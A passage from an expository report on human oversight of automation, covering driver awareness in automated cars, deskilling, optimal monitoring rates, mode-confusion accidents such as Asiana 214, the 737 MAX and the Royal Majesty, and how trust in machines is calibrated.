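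Recent driving research suggests that people may not notice this loss in themselves. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study led by George Nasser at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants drove about six kilometres in automated and non-automated modes, rated their own situation awareness and responded to hazards. Some hazards came with a warning, such as another car's indicator, and others were sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Drivers in automated mode rated their awareness higher than those in non-automated mode did, but travelled further before reacting to both kinds of hazard.

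Driving skill does not fade over six kilometres, so the delay must have come from attention or readiness. The self-ratings matter for design because drivers who feel fully aware have no reason to look harder, and a manufacturer who surveys them will get reassuring answers. But nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and a short session cannot show whether months of use would make drivers warier or more relaxed.

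How drivers use the attention that automation frees also affects their situation awareness. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* compared manual driving with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and with cars that also steer. Drivers who took up other tasks had poorer situation awareness under both kinds of automation than in manual driving.

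### Performance before and after a failure

If automating more of a task makes people slower to recover when the machine fails, a designer has to weigh the everyday benefit against the slower recovery. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They distinguished four stages at which a machine can help. In a hospital, for example, it might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or carry out the treatment with an automatic pump. They counted a system as having a greater degree of automation if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

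Kendall's tau, calculated for each experiment, measures how consistently performance rose or fell as the degree of automation increased. It runs from −1 (always fell) to +1 (always rose).

| What the experiments measured | Average tau | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | +0.51 | More automation, better performance |
| Main task by hand after a complete failure | −0.34 | More automation, worse recovery |
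| Situation awareness | −0.29 | More automation, less awareness |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | Lighter work, but not a statistically reliable result |

The harm seemed most likely when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. This suggests a designer who is unsure about a task might automate the diagnosis and leave the decision to a person, at least if the person has time to make it.

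A tau shows the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, but not its size. A tau of −0.34 might reflect a delay of half a second or half a minute. The average also hides that some experiments found no loss of performance after a failure. A design that makes recovery worse may still be safer overall if failures are rare enough. Suppose greater automation prevents ten accidents a year in routine use and adds two when it fails. The designer should still choose it, but also try to prevent the two added accidents.

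A more basic question is whether laboratory results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected their studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers should study them directly and draw design principles from what they find. If they are right, a carmaker can learn from the 18 experiments what problems to look for, but still has to test its own system with its own drivers.

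### How skill fades

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Evidence from routine work is harder to collect, because an employer would have to record how well people performed without the machine before and after introducing it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

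The study measured real work by experienced doctors, which the simulator experiments could not do. But it did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or go without it, so a change in patients or workload over the same months could account for some of the drop. It also cannot show whether the doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or searched less thoroughly because they had got used to a computer pointing things out. If they had lost skill, they would need practice, but a habit of relying on prompts might disappear once they knew about it.

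Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where this was not possible. A simulator can reproduce only the faults that someone has thought of, so she also wanted operators trained in general strategies, including practice on rare events that the trainer knew about but the trainee did not. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

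Drivers can practise by switching the automation off, at no cost to the manufacturer. This maintains their steering and braking skills, but it does not prepare them to take over suddenly from a car that has been driving itself.

### How often a person should check a reliable machine

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki challenged the assumption made so far, that a missed failure is a sign of poor monitoring. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal when poor system design may be at fault. They argue that a person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and so should rarely check a machine that hardly ever fails. Even someone who checks at the best rate will miss failures that begin and do their damage between two checks. To show that a person was complacent, an investigator would have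 to work out the best rate and then show that the person checked less often.

The best rate of checking balances the loss from checking against the loss from finding a fault late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship's officer compares the displayed position with a second instrument. Each check causes a loss of 1 unit because it takes time from other duties. A position fault arises once in 100 hours on average and causes a loss of 200 units for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the officer checks every T hours, a fault will last T/2 hours on average before the next check, so the expected loss from faults is (1/100) × (T/2) × 200 = T units per hour. The loss from checking is 1/T units per hour.

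| Hours between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Expected cost of faults per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

In this example, the officer should check once an hour. In general, the best interval between checks is √(2c/λk), where c is the loss from making one check, λ is the number of faults per hour and k is the hourly loss from an unnoticed fault. Because of the square root, an instrument that fails a hundredth as often needs a tenth as many checks. The officer should then check every ten hours, and would be right to become less watchful as the instrument proved reliable.

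Now suppose that one unusual fault puts the ship on the rocks within 20 minutes. Hourly checks would miss such a fault two times out of three. Investigators would find that the officer had not looked at the second instrument since the fault began. They might call that complacency, even though the officer had followed the best schedule for the faults anyone had expected.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this reasoning to experimental data by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy for monitoring that task was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier results, the model showed that people whose automation was highly reliable at a constant level monitored it less efficiently than they could have. Their monitoring became more efficient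 over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. They may have been learning how to share their attention. So Moray and Inagaki were right that a low detection rate alone cannot show complacency.

The argument is less useful to the driver of a Level 2 car, because a missed hazard on the road does all its harm at once. Suppose a car fails to respond to a hazard once in 500 hours, and the driver can still avoid a collision by noticing the hazard within four seconds. A driver who looks up every four seconds will catch every hazard the car misses, and one who looks up every eight seconds will catch half. Each extra look reduces the risk by the same amount until the driver is looking up every four seconds, so if one look is worth the effort, all of them are. Looking is worth the effort because a collision could kill someone, so the driver should never look away for more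 than four seconds.

If the car misses one hazard every 500 hours on average, a driver who has to look up every four seconds will look 450,000 times for each missed hazard. Experience will not teach most drivers early on that these looks are necessary, because if the missed hazards come at random, about two drivers in three will get through their first 200 hours without meeting one. A driver who starts looking up only every ten seconds is making a dangerous mistake, but the designer could have predicted it from these figures.

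For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, instead of depending on the operator. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. A carmaker that cannot yet make its cars brake reliably for stopped vehicles could lower the maximum speed to give the driver more time, or leave the steering to the driver, who then has to keep looking at the road.

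## Showing the operator what the machine is doing

A driver who keeps looking at the road can still be wrong about what the car is doing. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver in a 2020 road study of the Tesla Model S who thought the car was steering itself. He noticed that he was having to turn the wheel to stay in his lane, and only realised his mistake when he then saw that the blue symbol for automated steering was missing from the dashboard.

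This was an automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect or, as here, fails to do something the operator did expect. No harm followed because the driver's hands were on the wheel. If he had let go, he would have made a mode error, which means taking an action that is right for one mode while the machine is in another. A machine's mode determines what it controls and how it responds to commands. A driver may let go of the wheel when hands-free steering is on, but not when only the cruise control is on.

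### How a surprise arises

Researchers first studied automation surprises in airliners. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator flights. It describes cockpit automation as strong, meaning that it can fly a long series of manoeuvres by itself. The automation is sometimes silent, changing what it is doing without making the change obvious. It is also difficult to direct when time is short, and the crew may know what they want but not which entries will produce it.

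A surprise usually starts well before anyone notices it. A pilot makes a wrong entry, or the system changes mode because of its own logic and sensor readings, and from then on the crew are mistaken about what the machine is set up to do. Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom discovered the mistake from the displays, even though the right information may have been there. They discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the machine acted without a command immediately beforehand, the crew had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

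Vertical navigation (VNAV), the function that flies an airliner's programmed climb or descent, can meet all three conditions, as *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* explains. In one mode, VNAV holds the aircraft to a planned descent path, which the computer has calculated using a wind forecast. In an unexpected tailwind, the aircraft must speed up to stay on the path. VNAV lets the speed rise to a limit and lets the aircraft drift up to 150 feet above the path. If that isn't enough, VNAV switches to another mode, which controls speed and no longer holds the path. The pilots have not pressed anything, but the aircraft is no longer flying the descent they programmed and may cross a point too high. The logic behind these mode changes is complicated, and flight manuals do not explain it clearly.

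Pilots can read the current mode from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short codes at the top of the main flight display. When the mode switches as described above, the code goes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD". In a 2001 study by Mumaw and colleagues, crews typically spent less than 5% of their time looking at this strip. Another study from the same year offers an explanation. After pressing a button, pilots can usually confirm the new mode from how the throttles move and the aircraft responds. They learn that these cues are reliable, so they have little reason to read the codes. This habit fails when the mode changes without a button press, because pilots are not then waiting for a response.

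Poor feedback also does the most harm when the crew are busiest. When something goes wrong, they have to monitor more instruments, talk to each other more and make decisions faster. If the automation is awkward to query or reprogram, they have to deal with that at the same time. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. It explains why a design can seem adequate in a calm demonstration but cause trouble during an approach in bad weather.

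### What, why and what next

Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" In a 1996 NASA report, Charles Billings summarized the problem by saying that pilots often did not know what their flight management systems were doing, why they were doing it, or what they would do next. These three questions are a useful test for a display because each requires different information.

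In the tailwind example, the code "VNAV SPD" shows a pilot who knows the code what the machine is doing, but not that the tailwind caused the change or that the aircraft will now stay above its planned path. A more useful display might add that the aircraft is 400 feet above that path because of a tailwind and will miss the next altitude restriction unless the crew add drag. The existing system does show "DRAG REQUIRED", but on the programming keypad's screen and only once the problem has developed.

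Showing what the machine will do next is probably the most valuable of the three, because it lets the crew act before the aircraft does something wrong. It is also the hardest, because the machine's next action depends on events that have not happened yet. Woods has proposed "What's Next" diagrams that trace what each automated system will do as a situation develops, but he says only custom-made examples exist so far. The case for showing reasons is less certain. In one study he summarises, explanations from an AI system did not improve people's performance with it. An explanation takes time to read, and a crew who already know what the aircraft will do next may not need one to correct it.

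### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995. The autopilot steered along a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current.

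The autopilot's software could not detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates as though they were satellite positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. On the evening of 10 June it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

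The officers believed the satellites were still fixing their position, and their routine checks seemed to confirm it. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, reports that the same receiver supplied the autopilot, the map on the radar screen and the positions that officers plotted by hand on a paper chart. All three therefore had the same error and agreed with one another. The receiver did display "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position, but each code was about a sixth the size of the position figures on either side of it.

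The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land to find the ship's position independently of GPS. The master did not notice the difference between the two receivers' readings until the ship was aground. The autopilot had a position alarm, which the crew had set to 200 metres, but it compared the GPS receiver's output with the autopilot's own estimate, not with the Loran position. Once the GPS output and the estimate both came from dead reckoning, they drifted together.

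The position error grew to 17 miles over about 33 hours, an average of roughly half a mile an hour. If the autopilot had compared the GPS position with the Loran position, an error growing at that rate would have passed the alarm's widest setting, 990 metres, in little more than an hour. NTSB concluded that such a comparison, with an alarm, might have prevented the accident. It also found that the receiver should have sent a message with its data identifying whether it was using satellites or dead reckoning. The cue was therefore missing partly because of wiring and software. An officer could not have got it by reading the chart more carefully, but could have by comparing the two receivers by eye.

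### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were making a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying was new to the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet he selected a mode for changing altitude. The crew had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the autopilot began to climb towards it. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

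That combination put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the thrust levers where the pilot put them. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft at 137 knots. At 500 feet the speed was about right, but only because the aircraft was passing through that speed as it slowed. The engines remained at idle, and the speed fell to little more than 100 knots. The crew tried to climb away below 100 feet, which was too late. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

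The mode annunciator showed "HOLD" throughout, which someone who did not know the system could easily take to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. The crew got no prompt warning that nothing was controlling the speed any more. The low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was already low and slow with its engines at idle. In some other modes, the 777's autothrottle could activate by itself and add power if the speed fell too low, but it did not do so in HOLD. A pilot who knew about this protection but not the exception would have had a mistaken reason to watch the speed less closely.

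The crew also made ordinary flying errors. Three pilots were in the cockpit with airspeed indicators in front of them, and checking the speed is a basic duty on any approach. US investigators blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, but also found that the complexity of the automatic systems and poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training contributed to the crash. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news item, attributes the crash partly to the crew's mistaken expectation about the autothrottle.

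### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Unlike the Asiana pilot, who had chosen the settings that led to the surprise, the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not switch on the function that brought down two aircraft. Most had never heard of it, and Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing added the function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. When that sensor indicated that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

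Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew treated this as an instrument problem and looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the electric trim switch on his control column to raise it, and five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

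Nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed could have pointed to the cause, but Boeing's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Experience of earlier 737s also misled the pilots, because pulling back on the control column in those aircraft stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. It did not stop MCAS. The pilots could have switched off the electric trim, as another crew had done the day before when the same aircraft had the same fault. That crew reached their destination without having been told about MCAS, so the situation was recoverable, though not easy to recognise.

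Boeing then reminded airlines of the procedure for switching off the electric trim. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced a similar sensor fault and switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines near take-off power, and air pressure on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. The second crew knew more than the first about what the machine could do, but they still had to pick out the right facts among several simultaneous warnings and apply a remedy that worked only if they had also controlled the aircraft's speed.

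### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui was mapping a reef off the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa. The crew ordered a turn away from the reef, but the ship kept heading towards land because the autopilot was still on. The crew concluded that the controls for the thrusters, the swivelling propellers that drive and steer the ship, had failed. The ship ran onto the reef, caught fire and later sank. All 75 people aboard escaped.

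A ship that doesn't respond to a steering command may have a broken thruster or a working autopilot, and it moves the same way in both cases. The crew believed the thrusters had failed, which fitted what they saw, so they did not question it. The navy's court of inquiry found that standard procedure after a loss of control was to check that the ship was under manual control, and that nobody did. A screen on the bridge showed whether the autopilot was on, but the crew had to think to look at it. If the thruster controls had displayed a message whenever the autopilot overrode a steering command, the crew could have told the two causes apart without having to remember to check.

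A simple correction could have kept either ship off the reef or shoal, and for most of the approach one could also have prevented the Asiana crash. Woods and Sarter describe such accidents as "going sour". A small event starts a recoverable situation, but the way people and machine together handle it turns it into a disaster. Afterwards, outsiders who know the cause wonder how the crew missed it.

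### How common surprises are

*Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, so they had roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed or altitude.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* found a similar rate for the narrower problem of mode confusion, in which pilots are mistaken about which mode the automation is in. The 145 pilots surveyed in June 2021 reported an average of 2.01 confusions in the previous year, with a margin of error of 0.40, and a third reported none. Avi-Go credits a survey with the same number of pilots, average and main cause to a researcher named Joris Field, but the figures appear to come from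 the Brazilian study.

In that survey, 89% of the pilots thought the modes controlling height and speed together were the most confusing. When pilots named modes that had confused or surprised them, three VNAV modes accounted for about 61% of the mentions. They considered approach, go-around and descent the phases most prone to confusion, and nobody chose cruise. The escalation principle predicts trouble in those three busy phases, though they are also when modes change most often.

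Both surveys depend on volunteers' memories. The Brazilian survey recruited partly through a crew association at one airline, so 81% of its respondents flew the Boeing 737. Only 12 flew Airbus aircraft and 7 flew Embraers, too few to compare manufacturers. Neither survey could count confusions that pilots never noticed, such as when the autothrottle was in the wrong mode on an approach but the pilot happened to add power anyway.

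Crews are evidently good at catching automation surprises, and the equipment rarely helps them. In Brazil, 81% of confusions came to light because the pilot noticed, 17% because a colleague did and only 1% through an alert. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots had noticed the latest surprise themselves and 7% had learned of it from an alert. These figures may understate the value of alerts, because pilots may not remember an event as a surprise if an alert prompted them to correct it at once.

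De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch answers to test whether complacency explains surprises, as the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* would suggest. They reasoned that if it did, pilots should trust the system less after a surprise, need an alert or a colleague to discover it, and name too much trust as a cause. But 59% reported no loss of trust, and most had discovered the surprise on their own. These results fit the rival account, in which people keep interpreting what they see to fit their expectations until the mismatch becomes too large.

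The pilots' own explanations are weaker evidence for it. Too much trust came up in 38 of 180 surprises (about one in five), and De Boer and Dekker give 19% for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. The most common explanation, at 63%, was a malfunction. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, De Boer and Dekker infer that the pilots had not understood the system. Their interpretation is plausible, but the pilots did not report this themselves.

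### What eighteen accidents and incidents had in common

Surveys describe everyday surprises, most of which crews correct within moments. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen more serious cases, which were incidents and accidents. Besides the ambiguous cues and lack of time already described, Woods lists several of the study's findings about how one automated system affects another.

Automation sometimes counteracted or overrode the crew as they tried to fix a problem, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. One system could also hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can mask a fault, and the same problem arises between the many interacting systems in a cockpit. A backup could also fail along with the system it was meant to replace, because two systems that looked independent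 might share a sensor or a data source. The Royal Majesty's chart, radar map and autopilot had the same weakness.

Systems intended to protect against failures could themselves fail. A missed alert delayed the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert led them to take the wrong action. Crews could also be unsure which system controlled which function, and sometimes they could not see that the automation's settings had changed. Crews still usually resolved the trouble, by switching systems off or changing their settings. A display that shows only each system's current mode is not enough for this, because crews also need to know which systems depend on the same information and what else will stop working if they turn one off.

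Avi-Go reports that a 2013 review for the US aviation regulator found automation surprise in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents it examined. Like the eighteen cases, the review covers only flights that went wrong, so its percentages can't show how risky a single surprise is. They are consistent with the surveys if surprises are common but usually harmless, and dangerous mainly when combined with fatigue, bad weather, weak teamwork or lack of time.

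### Testing mode awareness in cars

Drivers can confuse modes too, now that one car may have several. Mode awareness means knowing which modes the car has, what each one does, and which one is on. Road studies of the Tesla Model S found that drivers often lost track of which mode was on. In a six-month trial in 2017, the researcher Mica Endsley sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes, because the lever for cruise control and automated steering was just below the one for the indicators. In a 2020 study, drivers often realized they were in the wrong mode only when the car behaved unexpectedly or a researcher pointed it out.

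The Dutch infrastructure ministry wanted to know whether regulators could check for such problems before approving a car for sale. Van der Ploeg and colleagues, at the research institute TNO, adapted an engineering standard called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. An assessor first uses the manual to list the car's modes and the conditions for each, then draws a diagram of every way the car can switch between modes. For each transition, the assessor writes down every signal between car and driver and asks whether it could fail to be sent, noticed or understood. Each possible failure then becomes a test in the real car.

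The testers tried the method around Düsseldorf in a BMW 740d, which offers everything from manual driving to Level 3. Its Level 3 mode works only in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. The manual misled them into thinking that the car would switch by itself from hands-on to hands-free assistance when conditions allowed. In fact, the dashboard showed that hands-free mode was ready, and the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. The manual also described green lights on the steering wheel for both modes. The testers had enabled these lights, but they came on only for requests to take over.

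A more serious problem arose when the car left its Level 3 mode. The traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. In this mode it ignores the accelerator unless the driver is holding the wheel, and he was touching the wheel without gripping it firmly. This follows an international regulation meant to prevent drivers from leaving automated mode by accident. The driver knew he had to take over but was mistaken about how to do it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest adding a spoken prompt to grip the wheel. Other test drivers took over without trouble when the traffic gave them no reason to press the accelerator first.

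On another drive, the car detected roadworks and displayed that Level 3 mode was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took this for an early reminder, and the request to take over came suddenly. He was watching the road and responded in time. A driver reading a phone might have missed the message, or guessed that "soon" meant half a minute.

The trial shows that an outside assessor with a manual and a car can find real defects, some within a few seconds of driving, but not how many remain. The accelerator problem appeared only because a queue cleared just after the driver switched on Level 3, and van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of tests probably missed other such combinations. They did not estimate how likely each confusion was to cause a crash, so a regulator could not yet use the method to decide which defects should keep a car off the market.

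### Why behaviour can mislead the tester

Assessors can't observe confusion directly, so they often infer how many drivers are confused by watching whether drivers do what the current mode requires. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this method can both miss confused drivers and count drivers who aren't confused. Their example is a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system. The table lists the possibilities.

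| | Watches the road | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the car is in Level 2 | Is doing what the mode requires | Thinks the message is worth the risk |
| Believes that the car is in Level 3 | Watches out of habit, caution or chance | Thinks that texting is allowed |

Only the driver in the bottom right-hand cell has made a mode error. The driver above has knowingly misused the system, and the driver to the left is confused but does not show it. Judging confusion by behaviour alone can therefore distort a result. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 drivers in Level 2 wrongly believe they are in Level 3, and that 80% of them text, compared with 10% of the other 950. The researcher will see 135 drivers texting, of whom only 40 are confused. Counting every texting driver as confused would give nearly three times the true number of confused drivers and still miss the 10 who do not text.

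The other measures have weaknesses too. A slow response to a request to take over may come from tiredness. Signs of stress, such as a faster heartbeat, can have many causes. Drivers may misread a questionnaire about what they believe, and stopping them mid-drive to ask which mode is on prompts them to look at the dashboard. Plum and Shi therefore favour combining measures. Kurpiers and colleagues did this in 2020, testing drivers' knowledge of the modes and recording where they looked and how they drove. Combining measures takes longer and is harder to do with many people.

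The extra work is worthwhile because the two kinds of texting driver need different remedies. A clearer display may correct a driver who thinks the car is in Level 3, but it won't stop one who has read the display correctly and texts anyway.

### Fewer modes, announced changes or more training

Removing a mode is the surest way to prevent people from confusing it with another. Where that isn't possible, designers can give each button and label only one meaning. Sherry, Feary and colleagues found that the VNAV button does different things in different situations, and that the same display can stand for different behaviour. They proposed a redesign to separate these functions and meanings, which they expected to help pilots and possibly to make the software cheaper to develop. VNAV is a good place to start because so much of the confusion reported in surveys involves it. Some airlines already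 simplify the cockpit by policy, and training managers told Woods and Sarter that their pilots did not use certain features.

Removing modes has a drawback, because designers usually add them for a reason. VNAV saves fuel, and a BMW with only one kind of assistance could not help the driver both in town and in a motorway queue. A designer can sometimes keep a function but make it less powerful. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both angle-of-attack sensors, acted only once each time they showed a high angle, and could not overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. A wrong reading would then have a smaller effect, which a pilot could correct without first working out the cause.

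Announcing mode changes costs less than redesigning the system, and the Royal Majesty is the best argument for it. The ship sailed for more than a day after the change, so the crew would have had ample time to respond to a clear alarm. In the Brazilian survey, about 35% of pilots chose monitoring the mode codes and calling out each change as the best protection against confusion. But crews can only call out changes they notice, and they seldom look at the codes when they have not pressed a button.

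An alarm for every change would make the important ones easy to miss. Sounds and large messages are better reserved for changes that the operator did not command and that take away something they rely on, such as speed control or a satellite position. The announcement must also state the consequence. The Asiana cockpit displayed "HOLD", but "speed not controlled" would have been harder to misread. Even a loud announcement doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 lost control of the plane after their autopilot disconnected with a warning.

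The industry turns most readily to training, partly because it leaves the machine as it is. There is room for more of it. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by an aircraft. The share who gave complete and correct answers ranged from 86% for one case to 19% for another, and fell as the automation became more complex. Bender (2025) found that flight instructors taught automation inconsistently, and recommended dedicated lessons and more time using it in a simulator or in flight.

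However, pilots' scores in Mauro and colleagues' study were unrelated to their flying experience, their experience with automation or where they had trained. Existing training had apparently not closed the gap, though better training might. In both surveys, less experienced pilots had more surprises, so experience may teach pilots to avoid or catch trouble without teaching them how the system works. Airlines also have limited time for training. Managers told Woods and Sarter that their airlines taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When training methods improved, companies tended to shorten the course instead of teaching more.

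Training also cannot prepare crews for every surprise. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes an accident for which pilots had no suitable training, no written guidance and no likely experience that could have prepared them. The Lion Air crew could not have studied a function that Boeing had left out of their manual. The Ethiopian crew had the written procedure but had not practised it in a simulator with all the warnings sounding at once. Training is most useful for problems that someone has identified but cannot yet remove, and it needs to include the confusion that surrounds them. The Manawanui crew needed only one drilled habit, checking the autopilot whenever the ship failed to respond to the helm.

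Carmakers can rely on instruction even less than airlines can because, as the BMW tests showed, a driver can read the manual carefully and still misunderstand the system. They can simplify the controls before the car goes on sale, and test whether each remaining mode change is clear to ordinary drivers. If the accelerator does nothing until the driver grips the wheel, pressing it should at least trigger a prompt to do so.

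## Matching trust to what the machine can do

A driver who knows that automated steering is on may still expect the car to brake for a stopped lorry. The driver's trust is then mistaken, even though the display is correct. The 2004 review that defined trust as an attitude also described what people base their trust on and how it can fail to match what the machine can do.

### What people base their trust on

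Lee and See divide the information behind a person's trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does now and has done before, such as how reliably a driver-assistance system has kept the car in its lane. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. A driver who knows that the system's radar filters out echoes from stationary objects has process information. Purpose is what the designers built the machine to do. An owner's manual gives this information when it lists the roads the system is meant for.

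These kinds of information can conflict. Hours of steady lane-keeping give a driver reason to trust the car, but knowing how its radar works is a reason to doubt that it will detect a stopped vehicle.

Most drivers have far more information about how the car has performed than any other kind, because every trip adds some, and they infer the rest. For example, a driver may reason that a car that has never hit anything must be able to detect everything. Lee and See report that trust is steadier when it has several bases than when it has only one, which can leave it fragile. They also cite a 1988 study of industrial operators, whose trust in new technology began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how it worked and ended in faith. A driver can go from trial and error to faith without learning how the technology works.

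### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If a car handles 95% of the hazards it meets and its driver expects it to handle about 95%, the driver's trust is well calibrated. A driver who expects 100% overtrusts the car, while one who expects 50% distrusts it and may leave a useful function switched off, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

Trust that is accurate on average can still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a car responds to 99% of moving vehicles but only 40% of stationary ones, and its driver expects it to respond to 96% and 94%. The driver's resolution is poor because the expected rates differ by only 2 percentage points, while the actual rates differ by 59.

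Trust is specific when a person trusts the right function at the right moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the steering but not the braking. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts the camera less while the sun is low and more again once the sun is behind a hill.

A general warning not to overtrust the car can lower a driver's trust in all its features, including lane-keeping that is reliable. To improve the resolution or specificity of that trust, the driver has to learn which situations are difficult for the car.

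A person's general willingness to trust machines is a poor guide to how well they will monitor one. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment with an automatic system of constant reliability. People who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust, though Lee and See say this needs more research. An employer who screened out trusting applicants might lose the better monitors.

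### Sorting decisions into right and wrong reliance

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they often measure what people do with a machine's advice. They sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. The other two combinations are appropriate.

The table gives invented figures for three people who answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions with a machine's help. The machine answers 160 of the questions correctly and 40 incorrectly.

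| Person | Right advice followed (of 160) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Agreement with the machine | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 160 | 40 | 100% | 80% |
| Checks now and then | 152 | 30 | 91% | 81% |
| Checks carefully | 136 | 10 | 73% | 83% |

The careful checker agrees with the machine least, 73% of the time, and gets the most answers right. But low agreement is not a good sign in itself. Someone who rejected 27% of the advice at random would agree just as often but get only about 64% of the answers right.

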